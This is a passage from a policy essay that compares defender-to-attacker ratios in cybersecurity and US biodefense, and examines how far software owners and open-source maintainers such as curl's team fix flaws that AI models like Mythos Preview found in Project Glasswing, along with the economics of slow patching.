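If 35 groups had 100 participants each, there would be 3,500 ransomware attackers. That estimate excludes other criminals and all government hackers. In 2023 Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, told Congress that Chinese hackers would outnumber the bureau's cyber staff by at least 50 to 1 even if those staff worked on nothing else. Wray was asking for money, and he compared a whole country's hackers with one agency's staff. Still, defenders' numerical advantage does depend on which defenders one counts, because a power company under attack from a foreign intelligence service can't call on the 5.5 million defenders who work elsewhere.

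### What the United States spends on biodefense

Most U.S. civilian biodefense money passes through two parts of the Department of Health and Human Services. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) develops, buys and stores medical countermeasures, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks disease and supports state and local health departments. The amounts below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, an analysis of the spending law for fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026).

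| Program (millions of dollars) | What it pays for | 2025 | President's request, 2026 | Enacted, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | Late-stage development of vaccines, drugs and tests | 1,015 | 654 | 1,050 |
| Project BioShield | First purchases of products with little or no commercial market | 825 | 725 | 850 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | Storing, replacing and delivering supplies | 980 | 750 | 1,000 |
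| Pandemic influenza | Flu vaccines and the capacity to make them | 315 | 308 | 308 |
| Hospital preparedness | Grants to get hospitals ready for emergencies | 305 | 30 | 307 |
| CDC preparedness and response | Mostly grants to state and local health departments | 938 | 594 | 914 |
| **Total** | | **4,378** | **3,061** | **4,429** |

The president asked for a cut of about 30% across these six programs, which would have nearly eliminated the hospital grants. Congress instead gave the programs about 1% more than the year before, which is a small cut after inflation. The administration has again asked for large cuts to the health department for 2027, and Faust (2026), in *The President's 2027 Budget wants the destroy the CDC again*, expects Congress to refuse again. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its last five spending bills for 2027 only on November 16, more than six weeks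 into that fiscal year, so the 2026 amounts are the latest final ones.

These programs prepare for natural epidemics and for chemical and nuclear emergencies as well as for biological attacks, and the CDC grants maintain laboratories and emergency staff for any of these events. The total leaves out the Pentagon's programs and research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Adding NIH's work on countermeasures, nearly $3 billion in 2025, and the drug regulator's much smaller share brings civilian spending to at most about $8 billion a year. Reasonable estimates range from $4.4 billion to $8 billion, depending on how much basic research is counted as biodefense.

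### What the agencies say they need

In a July 2026 report, ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget*, the agencies estimated that medical countermeasures would cost $66.9 billion over fiscal years 2025 to 2029, leaving aside competing priorities. If funding stayed at the level the president requested for 2026, the agencies would be $33.5 billion short.

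The whole gap falls in the last three years, because the estimate uses actual or requested budgets for the first two. The agencies want $53.5 billion for 2027 to 2029, or nearly $18 billion a year, while flat funding would give them about $20 billion over those three years. BARDA's funding, which here includes BioShield and pandemic influenza, accounts for more than four-fifths of the gap. It would rise from $1.8 billion in 2026 to $13.7 billion in 2027. *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, a report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease center, puts the CDC's increase at 388%, but the figures in the agencies' own table give an increase of about 90%.

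Congress has already narrowed the gap a little by giving BARDA, BioShield, pandemic influenza and the stockpile several hundred million dollars more for 2026 than the president requested. Keeping those programs at the enacted level would reduce the gap by roughly $2 billion over the three years, leaving more than $31 billion unfunded.

The agencies that would receive the money produced this estimate, mostly by professional judgment, and according to the covering letter it does not replace the president's budget. Prashant Yadav, a specialist in medical supply at the Council on Foreign Relations, told CIDRAP that the estimate doesn't outline a cohesive plan of action. The Alliance for Biosecurity, a coalition of companies that would sell the products, wants about $4.4 billion for BARDA, BioShield, pandemic influenza and the stockpile in 2027, while the agencies put the need for the same programs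 at $15.8 billion. The coalition is presumably asking for what it thinks Congress might pass.

The gap is not new. In the previous edition, ASPR put BARDA's need through 2027 at $29.5 billion above what Congress had provided in 2023. The new estimate covers only supplies, not the cost of making sure that clinics and health departments across the country can receive and use them.

Supplies also expire. The agencies expect the cost of restocking products first bought under BioShield to rise from $126 million in 2025 to $947 million in 2029, which is nearly the stockpile's entire current budget. A country that already has enough anthrax treatments must keep buying replacements, whereas a software patch, once written, can be copied for free and doesn't expire.

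### Money outside the United States

The United Kingdom's Biological Security Strategy of 2023 put the government's spending on biological security at about £1.5 billion a year. That is a lot for a country with a fifth of America's population, but the British definition is wider and includes animal and plant diseases, so the two countries' figures aren't directly comparable.

For poorer countries, the main new source of preparedness money is the Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has hosted since 2022 and which pays for disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers. In its first two rounds it awarded $885 million in grants, spread over 75 countries and several years. When governments were planning the fund, the World Bank and the World Health Organization estimated that preparedness needed an extra $10.5 billion a year in international money, more than ten times what the two rounds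 awarded in total. The weakest laboratories, where an outbreak is most likely to go unnoticed, depend on this fund.

### The public health workforce

State and local health departments in the United States employ more than 200,000 people, and the CDC had roughly 13,000 employees at the start of 2025. Only a small minority of these workers prepare for emergencies of any kind, and very few work on deliberate attacks.

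They would still do most of the work in an attack, because the first steps are the same as in a natural outbreak. Cases have to be noticed, samples tested, contacts traced and drugs handed out. The response to bird flu gives an idea of the labor involved. Between April 2024 and March 2026, federal, state and local staff monitored more than 23,300 people who had been exposed to infected animals and tested more than 1,030 who had symptoms, according to ASPR. The United States had confirmed only 71 human cases by February 2025, and the virus was not spreading between people.

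In the best-known estimate of the shortfall, from 2021, the de Beaumont Foundation, a public health charity, and the Public Health National Center for Innovations estimated that state and local health departments needed 80,000 more full-time staff, an increase of about 80%. They used health departments' own data to work out how many staff it takes to provide a basic package of services that every community should have, then subtracted the staff already doing that work. The package includes infectious disease control and emergency preparedness, but also maternal health, food safety and the prevention of chronic disease. The 80,000 is therefore a shortage across the ordinary health service on which biodefense relies, rather than a shortage of biodefense workers specifically. The estimate predates both the temporary hiring of the pandemic years and the cuts that followed.

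ISC2 estimated the 2024 shortage of security workers at 87% of the existing workforce, and the public health shortage was about 80%. Because the shortages are so similar, they are unlikely to explain any difference between the fields. Both estimates come from people inside the profession, who tend to think they need more staff.

The recent cuts are easier to document than the shortage, although courts and Congress have undone some of them:

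- **Federal jobs.** In March 2025 the health department announced that it would shrink from 82,000 to 62,000 full-time employees, about half through layoffs and half through departures, with some 2,400 of the jobs going at the CDC. In June it took back more than 400 CDC employees. In October, during a government shutdown, it sent layoff notices to about 1,300 CDC staff and withdrew roughly 700 of them within days. The law that ended the shutdown in November reversed the layoffs made during it and barred new ones until the end of January 2026.
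- **Grants.** Also in March 2025, the department canceled about $11.4 billion in pandemic-era grants, most of it for state and local health departments. Twenty-three states and the District of Columbia sued, and in May a federal judge ordered the department to restore their money. The order did not cover states that had stayed out of the case. In February 2026 the administration moved to cancel another $600 million in public health grants to four states, and a judge temporarily blocked that too.

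Cuts do damage even when they are reversed. A laboratory scientist who receives a layoff notice in October and a withdrawal a week later may well start looking for another job, and a county that loses a grant in March and lets nurses go in April can't easily rehire them in June. Budget totals don't show this damage. Congress kept the CDC's preparedness money almost level in 2026, and someone who looked only at that line would conclude that little had happened. The totals also don't show what the money buys, such as when the government keeps BARDA's budget but cancels vaccine contracts.

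### The White House team

Very few people coordinate all this. About 30 people worked on biological security at the White House at the end of the Biden administration, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, which summarizes an August 2026 investigation by the Washington Post. They coordinated the agencies and advised senior officials on the science. After Donald Trump returned to office, his administration cut the team, closed the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy and shut the National Security Council's health security unit. At times nobody at the White House worked exclusively on biosecurity.

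The administration began to rebuild in 2026. It reopened the pandemic office in the spring, after an Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but experts told the Post that reopening it was not enough. In August, Politico reported a new initiative that involves the White House cybersecurity office and a senior health official. A former official who led the rapid development of a COVID-19 vaccine in Trump's first term is now at the Pentagon, working on ways to use AI against pandemics and biological warfare. A White House official said the administration had been developing policy on AI and biological safety for over a year, but did not address questions about staffing.

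The salaries of thirty biodefense staff are a tiny share of a budget of several billion dollars, but losing those people may matter more than losing many more people elsewhere, because no company or state government will do their job. Nothing in cybersecurity depends on so few people. For example, banks would keep installing patches even if the White House closed its cybersecurity office.

### How the ratios compare

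Any ratio of defenders to attackers requires an estimate of the number of attackers, which in biology is almost entirely a guess. Serious attempts at biological attack have been rare. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and ample money, but its attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s failed, and it then turned to nerve gas. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. Other plots have surely gone undetected, but even a generous estimate of their number leaves far fewer attackers than in cybercrime.

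The table gives a cautious and a generous version of each ratio. The cybersecurity figures are worldwide, while the biodefense figures compare American staff and money with would-be attackers anywhere. The numbers of attackers are assumptions chosen to show the range.

| Ratio | Cautious | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| Security workers per attacker | 14 (1.4 million full-time workers, 100,000 attackers) | 1,600 (5.5 million workers, 3,500 attackers) |
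| Public health workers per would-be attacker | 10 (10,000 preparedness staff, 1,000 attackers) | 20,000 (200,000 staff, 10 attackers) |
| Security spending per dollar of attackers' income | 5 (ten times the traced income) | 260 (ransomware payments only) |
| Biodefense spending per dollar that attackers have | 4 ($4.4 billion, 100 groups with $10 million each) | 800 ($8 billion, 10 groups with $1 million each) |

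With the traced income as it stands, security spending in 2025 was about 50 times what attackers took in ransoms and stolen cryptocurrency.

The ranges overlap too much to say with confidence which field has the larger advantage. But the top of the range is much higher in biology, and biology could have the larger advantage even without the assumptions in the most generous row. If the whole state and local workforce counts, as the whole security workforce does in the generous cyber estimate, defenders outnumber attackers by more in biology than in cybersecurity as long as fewer than about 125 people or groups in the world are seriously trying to carry out a biological attack. If only 10,000 preparedness staff count, there would have to be six or fewer such attackers. Adding other countries' health workers would raise both thresholds.

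Government programs could reverse this. At its height, the secret Soviet weapons program employed tens of thousands of people, and attackers in those numbers would far outnumber America's preparedness staff. The low estimate of attackers fits terrorists and lone individuals, the people Amodei worries AI will help. AI could also increase their number, but if AI coaching raised the number of capable attackers from 10 to 100, the most generous ratio of defenders to attackers would fall from 20,000 to 2,000, still higher than any of the estimates for cybersecurity.

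Almost everyone, including Amodei, is more worried about biology than about hacking. If numbers determined the risk, they should be at least as relaxed about biology.

A biological attack could do more harm than a cyberattack, which explains some of the fear but doesn't determine which side has the advantage. Practice might make some difference. Security teams are attacked often, so they get plenty of practice and a running count of their failures. A health department might go a generation without facing a deliberate epidemic, and it has to keep its budget through all the quiet years in between.

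The defenders are so numerous, and so much richer than the attackers, that lack of practice alone doesn't seem enough to explain why they expect to do badly. They may also gain too little from acting, or lack the power to act. It is easier to look for evidence in software, since a company that owns its code would seem to have both the motive and the authority to fix it.

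## Do software owners fix the flaws that AI finds in their own code?

Project Glasswing is the best test so far of whether owners fix the flaws that AI finds in their software. When Anthropic launched it on April 7, 2026, about 50 organizations received Mythos Preview to search software that they build or maintain. Anthropic also ran the model over more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported its findings to their maintainers, the people, often unpaid, who look after freely shared code. Unlike the organizations searching their own software, these maintainers learned of the flaws from an outside company.

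Anthropic chose the partners, and this was not designed as an experiment. Anthropic publishes step-by-step figures only for the open-source projects. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can't count the flaws that Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products and quietly patch.

Anthropic reported that by May 22 the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that most partners had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives a later total of at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July. That total comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be at least five times higher.

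None of these totals includes repairs. Large software companies do appear to be making them. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, the software developer Daniel Stenberg (2026) lists other examples from the spring, including 127 flaws fixed in Google's Chrome browser, up from 30, and at least 52 fixed by Apple, up from 20. It is harder to tell whether these companies are keeping up. Several Glasswing partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before, and a company that finds ten times as many flaws but ships only five times as many patches has a growing backlog.

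### The open-source scan, step by step

For open-source code, Anthropic published how many flaws had got through each step by May 22.

| Step | Flaws | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws of any severity | 23,019 | Mythos Preview |
| Those the model rated high or critical | 6,202 | Mythos Preview |
| Those that people then assessed | 1,752 | Six outside security firms, occasionally Anthropic |
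| Those that proved real | 1,587 | The same |
| Those that proved real and also high or critical | 1,094 | The same |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 | Anthropic and the firms |
| Reported high or critical flaws with a patch | 75 | Maintainers |

Assessment was slow because someone had to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity, check for an existing fix and write a detailed report. Nobody had yet looked at 4,450 of the 6,202 flaws, and another 827 had been confirmed but not yet reported. Maintainers can only fix flaws they know about, so it is fairer to judge them on the 530 reported to them, of which they had fixed 75, or 14%.

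The 530 include 175 flaws that only the model had rated high or critical, so they don't all come from the 1,094 confirmed flaws above them in the table. Anthropic had sent those 175 because some maintainers had asked for findings without waiting for a human check.

A 14% repair rate is close to the worst case in the earlier example of a program with 100 flaws, where better search by both sides always helped the attacker. But that example concerned flaws fixed in time, and many of these reports were only weeks old in May.

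Anthropic gave three reasons for the low count. Its disclosure policy gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw, and most of that time remained. It was probably missing some patches, because maintainers don't always announce them and it had to use Claude, its family of AI models, to look for the unannounced ones. It also conceded that the reports were adding work to an overloaded system. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. High- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average, though that average presumably leaves out unpatched bugs.

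### What happened after the 90 days

Enough time has passed to check the argument about the 90 days. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 reported flaws of all severities as of May 22, of which 97 (6%) had been patched. By November 2, the share had doubled but was still low, with 629 (12%) patched out of 5,087 reported across 680 projects (Anthropic, 2026).

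By then all of the May reports were more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had been for those first 1,596 flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them. The real share must be lower, since some of the patches were for later reports. However, Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals, and if the May figure contained many, the maximum would be somewhat higher than 39%.

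Patches that Anthropic missed probably explain part of the shortfall too. But for maintainers to have fixed half of the 5,087, Anthropic would need to have missed about 1,900 patches, three for every one it found. Maintainers' overload better explains most of the shortfall. Maintainers had not responded to 1,452 of the reports.

Some of the reports also didn't need a patch. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without an outside firm's review, and it warns that these may contain false positives. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers after such a review. Some of the rest were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many that it has confirmed.

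### VulnCheck's criticism

The security company VulnCheck has published much lower repair figures. Its September review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), found 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, out of 26,153 findings. Garrity noted that this didn't match Anthropic's dashboard, which showed 421 patches at the time. His next VulnCheck review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), found 217 fixed out of 37,966 and called the result a staggering failure.

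Cornelißen compared the November figures with Anthropic's and found that both sides had copied the numbers correctly but were counting different things. The 217 are ledger entries marked "fixed". The 629 are flaws for which a maintainer has released a fix, whether or not the maintainer answered the report. The two counts also grew at different rates. Between September and November, the ledger gained 15 fixes, while the dashboard's count of patches rose by 208.

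The larger number is the better measure of whether maintainers fix flaws, but it is harder to verify because the ledger doesn't mark the other 412 patches as fixed. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the model, so neither is a neutral source. Dividing either number by all 37,966 findings mostly measures how slowly people check the model's output, since only 5,087 had gone to maintainers.

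Garrity also doubts Anthropic's "true positive rate", the share of checked findings that turn out to be real, which rose from 90.8% in May to 94.2% in November. He asks how it could be so high when the ledger contains far more duplicates and withdrawn entries than fixes. It can be because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts duplicates as true positives, along with real bugs that a maintainer doesn't intend to fix, so a true positive may give the maintainer nothing useful to do. The rate also covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms reviewed, about 17% of the total. Anthropic gives priority to the serious ones, so the rate may not hold for the rest.

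Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger jumped from 2 in September to 1,670 in November. Most of the jump looks like corrected double counting, because Anthropic uses "duplicate" for two of its own findings that turn out to be the same bug. Garrity reads it as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, which would matter a great deal because those people could include attackers. The 18 flaws in his September review that maintainers had already patched before Anthropic reported them are better evidence for his worry.

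His strongest criticism is that Claude rates flaws as more severe than maintainers do. Among findings that both had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. In the spring, the outside firms had also confirmed only 62% of Claude's high and critical ratings. If nearly half of the alarming reports describe modest problems, an overworked maintainer may be right to leave some of them for later.

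### Companies that repaired their own code

Anthropic's most encouraging figure is for a different product, Claude Security, which customers used to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks of its public beta, Anthropic reported. The tool scans a company's own code, explains each flaw and how to reproduce it, and rates how likely the flaw is to be real. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*, it also writes instructions for a patch, which the user can open in Anthropic's coding agent to work through the fix. Customers were using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model that was weaker at this work than Mythos Preview. By about the same date, maintainers of open-source code had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic reported to them.

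While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

Anthropic attributes the speed of the Claude Security customers largely to ownership. Companies are fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually need volunteers who work through coordinated disclosure, the practice of reporting a flaw privately and allowing time for a patch before publishing it. This is just what the hopeful argument about incentives and control would predict. Unfortunately, the two groups differ in so many other ways that the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from ownership:

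- **Selection.** The companies had paid for Claude and chosen to run a scan, so they presumably had people ready to deal with the results. Most open-source maintainers had asked for nothing.
- **Delay.** A company can begin a repair the moment its scan ends. An open-source flaw may first wait for an outside firm to reproduce it and write it up.
- **Severity and difficulty.** Anthropic gave no severities for the 2,100 flaws. A missing check in an internal web application may take minutes to repair, while a change to a widely used library mustn't break the programs that rely on it.
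- **The missing total.** Anthropic didn't publish how many flaws Claude Security found. If it found 3,000, the customers did very well. If it found 50,000, their repair rate was lower than the maintainers'.

The same total is missing for Firefox, but making the browser open source evidently didn't stop Mozilla from repairing hundreds of flaws. Mozilla has paid engineers and decides what goes into each release. Many other open-source projects lack a staff like Mozilla's.

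### What happened at curl

Stenberg leads development of curl, a free program and code library that moves data across the internet and has many billions of installations. He has openly described how AI reports affect a small team.

Early AI bug reports to curl were often made up. One described a crash that had never happened in a function that didn't exist. To discourage these, curl stopped paying for bug reports on February 1, 2026. The quality then improved, and the volume kept rising. In late October, curl was getting about ten new reports a day, according to *Daniel's week, October 24, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026).

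That week, Stenberg (2026) announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that people should now report flaws of low or medium severity to the project publicly, because all the key maintainers were overloaded and outsiders might help with the work. Only reports of high or critical flaws would stay private. However, attackers can also read about a minor flaw before anyone has fixed it.

Curl then volunteered for more reports by joining OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that sends findings to open-source projects without human review. In *Daniel's week, November 14, 2026*, Stenberg (2026) says he joined because Anthropic had found a high-severity flaw in curl. Anthropic had started the service because its own reviewers couldn't keep up. They had checked about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service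 for open-source software* (2026).

The first email arrived on November 5 and listed 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Real bug, but no security risk | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

He said the reports were of high quality but classified bugs as vulnerabilities far too often. The curl team had also recently tightened its definition of a vulnerability, which lowers the confirmed share. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a far better result from penetration testers who assessed an early version of the scanner. Of 97 findings, 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid. All 97 had been rated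 high or critical, whereas the scanner had rated 44 of curl's 45 findings as low. Curl is also among the most heavily examined programs in the world, so an AI scan probably finds fewer serious flaws there than in code that nobody has checked.

By November 18, just under two weeks after the email, the team had dealt with 30 of the 41 genuine problems. That is much faster than Anthropic's totals would suggest for open-source maintainers.

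| Who received the findings | Findings | Known fixes | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects, high or critical only, May 22 | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| Open-source projects, all severities, November 2 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| curl, November 5 to 18 | 45 | 30 | 67% |
| 15 open-source projects that KIberschutz scanned | 120 | about 96 | 80% |
| Claude Security customers, first three weeks | Unknown | 2,100 | Unknown |
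| Mozilla, Firefox 150 | Unknown | 271 | Unknown |

KIberschutz is a small scanning service that Cornelißen's website runs. He says it checks every finding and attaches a reproducible demonstration before a maintainer sees it. He has an interest in making the service look good, and he doesn't say how severe the flaws were or how long the repairs took. Still, the 80% figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that volunteers are simply unable to fix flaws.

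Anthropic's 5,087 reports average about seven per project and KIberschutz's 120 average eight, so the number of reports per project doesn't explain the difference either. More likely explanations are how the reports were checked beforehand, which projects were chosen, and how many reports each project was already getting from others. Curl's maintainers had asked for the findings and worked "fiercely" on them for days. Few teams could do that every month, and Stenberg is already considering leaving the program if the findings stay this trivial.

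Anthropic's explanation is therefore partly right. Owning the code helps, but maintainers who have time and trust the reports also fix most of the flaws reported to them.

### What repairs cost

AI has made it cheap to find flaws, but not to decide what to do about them. In his October talk, Stenberg quoted an example from Contrast Security, a security company that sells products in this area. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. If an engineer spent half an hour on each, reviewing them would cost $128,000, about 400 times the price of the scan, not including any repairs.

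Reviewing a finding may take longer than half an hour. Stenberg estimates that curl's maintainers need hours or even days to understand a report and decide whether it describes a vulnerability, and that better reports take longer. Reviewing the 3,560 findings at four hours each would cost about $1 million. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, he adds, fixing it is usually quick. A tool that only writes patches would therefore leave most of the work to curl's maintainers.

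Large companies can afford to hire extra people to deal with these flaws. Bank of America had about 3,000 security staff and temporarily added 1,000 contractors to work through flaws that Mythos and other AI models had found, according to Kobie (2026), in *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws*. Brian Moynihan, its chief executive, said the bank had spent hundreds of millions of dollars in a quarter. Fixing software accounts for only part of that sum, which also covers work on the bank's controls against money laundering after a near-record fine from US regulators. Assuming a rate of $1,000 a day each, 1,000 contractors would cost roughly $65 million over a quarter.

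The bank's response fits the argument that owners have the money and the motive to protect themselves. It also shows how much human labor a rich owner still needs even with some of the best AI tools. If a hundred companies of that size each hired 1,000 contractors, that would take 100,000 people, nearly 2% of the world's security workforce. Smaller organizations would compete for the same people.

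Patching too quickly also carries risks. Anthropic advises organizations to spend less time testing patches before installing them, because attackers will need less time to exploit a flaw, but the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 showed why testing matters. AI-written patches need particular care because they can introduce new risks, according to work by two security companies, 1Password and Veracode, cited by The Hacker News. For example, the fix proposed in the one completely wrong report that curl received would have replaced correct code with code that created the vulnerability the report warned about.

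A few of the patches suggested to curl's team were almost exactly what it needed, but more often a maintainer had to read a long report and write the fix. Companies with their own engineers face the same work, but they can at least assign someone to it.

### How much the unfixed flaws matter

Attackers seem to have used few of the published flaws that Anthropic found so far. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the CVE list, the main public register of software flaws, to Anthropic, and knows of attackers exploiting two. One was in Ghost, a website publishing system, and the other in Rejetto HTTP File Server, a file-sharing program. Anthropic's entries were about 0.5% of the 93,450 added to the list in 2026 by November 9.

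Garrity takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It does show that a rising count of discoveries is a poor measure of rising harm. It is weaker evidence about the unfixed flaws, because Anthropic normally keeps their details secret until the disclosure window closes, and attackers may not know about them yet. Victims also don't always find out how an intruder got in, so the two known cases are a minimum.

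The low rate of exploitation gives owners time to fix flaws, but only if other people don't find the same ones soon. At curl, Stenberg sees different people running similar tools and reporting the same bugs. An attacker with those tools could also find the bugs and would have no reason to report them.

### Who the evidence supports

The argument about incentives holds fairly well, even for open-source projects. Curl has no legal duty to fix anything, but Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, explains that its developers would damage the project's reputation if they stopped fixing flaws, and that some of them sell support contracts that promise secure releases. They therefore have reasons to make repairs, although their time is still limited.

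The argument about tools and spending holds for Bank of America, Mozilla and probably most of the Glasswing partners, but only the part about tools applies to volunteer projects. Anthropic will scan their code for free, but its *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes the service as meant for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This rule is sensible, since an overwhelmed maintainer would gain little from another 45 reports, but it directs the extra help to the projects that are coping best.

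A company that repairs its internal software, such as a bank fixing its payment system, can install the repair itself. Maintainers of shared code can change the code but can't update the copies that other people run, which number in the billions for curl. Anthropic likewise warns that its count of 629 patches doesn't measure how widely users have installed them.

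## Which organizations cannot or will not secure their software?

A maintainer's patch doesn't protect a hospital or a retailer until someone there installs it. Many organizations take months to install patches, and some never do. Some of these organizations have nobody with the time or skill. Others have decided, often without much thought, that patching quickly would cost them more than it saved.

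### Why the person who could fix a flaw often doesn't

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) argues that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical faults do. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) gives an example from banking. American banks generally had to refund disputed cash withdrawals unless they could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks mostly got away with insisting that their machines were secure. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud, apparently because their staff knew that complaints would not be taken seriously and became careless.

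Software buyers also have trouble telling secure products from insecure ones. Anderson and Moore compare this to a town with 50 good used cars, worth $2,000 each, and 50 bad ones, worth $1,000. If only the sellers know which is which, buyers will offer at most the average, $1,500. Nobody sells a good car at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to about $1,000. A software company that spends more on security likewise can't charge for it, because buyers can't check its claims. Companies compete instead on new features, which buyers can see.

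Insecure systems also harm outsiders. Anderson and Moore cite Varian's observation that someone might pay $20 to stop a virus from wiping his own disk, but not to stop his computer from attacking Microsoft's website.

Suppose a company sells appointment software to 10,000 clinics. A flaw gives each clinic a 1% chance per year of a breach that would cost it $20,000, so the expected loss is $200 per clinic and $2 million in total. A repair would cost the company $200,000 and save it only $50,000 in support calls and lost contracts, so the company leaves the flaw alone, although its customers would gain ten times what the repair costs. An extra $15 from each clinic would cover the $150,000 shortfall, but no clinic can check whether the repair works, and each would get it free if the others paid. The company would make the repair if it had to bear more than 7.5% of its customers' losses.

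The clinics might not install the patch anyway. If testing and installing it costs a clinic $300 and reduces its own expected losses by $200, the clinic is better off waiting. A breach might also cost its patients $50,000, which adds $500 to the total expected loss, but the clinic doesn't bear that loss.

### Trailing-edge organizations

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* applies this reasoning to "trailing-edge organizations", which have old software, few security staff and slow patching. It argues that most of them have avoided serious attacks because attackers were busy elsewhere. Skilled people had to do much of the work in an attack, and vulnerable companies far outnumbered the people able and willing to attack them. A company that expected to escape notice could therefore rationally spend very little on security.

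In this model, an attacker strikes when the expected return outweighs the cost of the attack and the risk of prison. AI makes attacks cheaper. In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated that one full AI attempt to attack a simulated company network cost about £65 (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). No public model completed the attack at that time, but the best ones got more than halfway.

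If an attacker could earn £2,000 from a company and each attempt requires £1,000 of skilled labor, attacking is profitable only when more than half of attempts succeed. If each attempt costs £65, attacking is profitable when more than 3.25% succeed. A company that stops 90% of attempts therefore becomes profitable to attack when the cost falls from £1,000 to £65, even though its defenses are the same.

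AI also gives organizations less time to install patches. One of the paper's authors used Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024, to exploit several serious flaws within hours, working only from their public descriptions and the code's change history. AI agents also don't work regular hours or reuse the same malware, so investigators lose some of the clues they use to identify attackers.

The prediction assumes that criminals will get capable models without effective safeguards, that attackers are short of labor rather than targets, and that organizations will respond slowly. There is good evidence for the last assumption. In a 2025 British government survey, 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. The share that patch on time is probably higher than 32%,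 since a small business may let its computers update automatically without having a written policy.

The paper's main case is Equifax, an American credit agency that had money and had been warned about its security. Years before its 2017 breach, an internal audit found eight problems with its patching and recommended automated tools and a proper inventory of its systems. Equifax hadn't finished this work when a serious flaw in Apache Struts, an open-source component, became public in March 2017. Its staff began patching at once but missed an old web application. Attackers entered in May, and Equifax took 76 days to notice them. They stole records on about 148 million Americans.

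In the same month, the WannaCry worm spread through Windows computers whose owners had not installed a two-month-old patch. It caused more than $4 billion in losses, but the attackers collected only about $250,000 in ransom, so an attack can be devastating even when it earns the attackers little. Both cases are from 2017 and are famous because they went so badly, so they can't show how often slow patching leads to a breach.

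For a 2026 survey, the Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, questioned 308 people who work on security. They most often blamed organizations' delays on the risk of breaking something (28%), followed by lack of time (22%), according to OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026). Abby Kearns, who wrote the article, runs a company that helped sponsor the survey.

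Only 30% of the teams had a dedicated security team or role for AI threats. Of those, 43% fixed most new alerts right away, compared with 23% of the rest. Even if the dedicated staff caused the whole difference, giving every team such staff would raise the overall share from about 29% to 43%, still less than half.

Organizations also have more to patch. In the survey, 60% said that AI coding tools had increased the number of outside components in their software, each of which needs updates. The Record reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organizations to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI rapidly uncovers old flaws. As software makers get better at finding flaws, organizations that already patch slowly are left with more publicly known holes.

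*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* recommends that each organization give one executive authority over security, keep a complete inventory of its systems, measure how long patches take to install, check suppliers' records, and start using AI to review code. It also recommends that governments let people sue companies that lose their data through unreasonably poor security, and subsidize audits for small organizations. Lawsuits would do much more to improve security at a company like Equifax, which could have afforded to do better, than in a town with no security staff.

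### Hospitals, cities and water utilities

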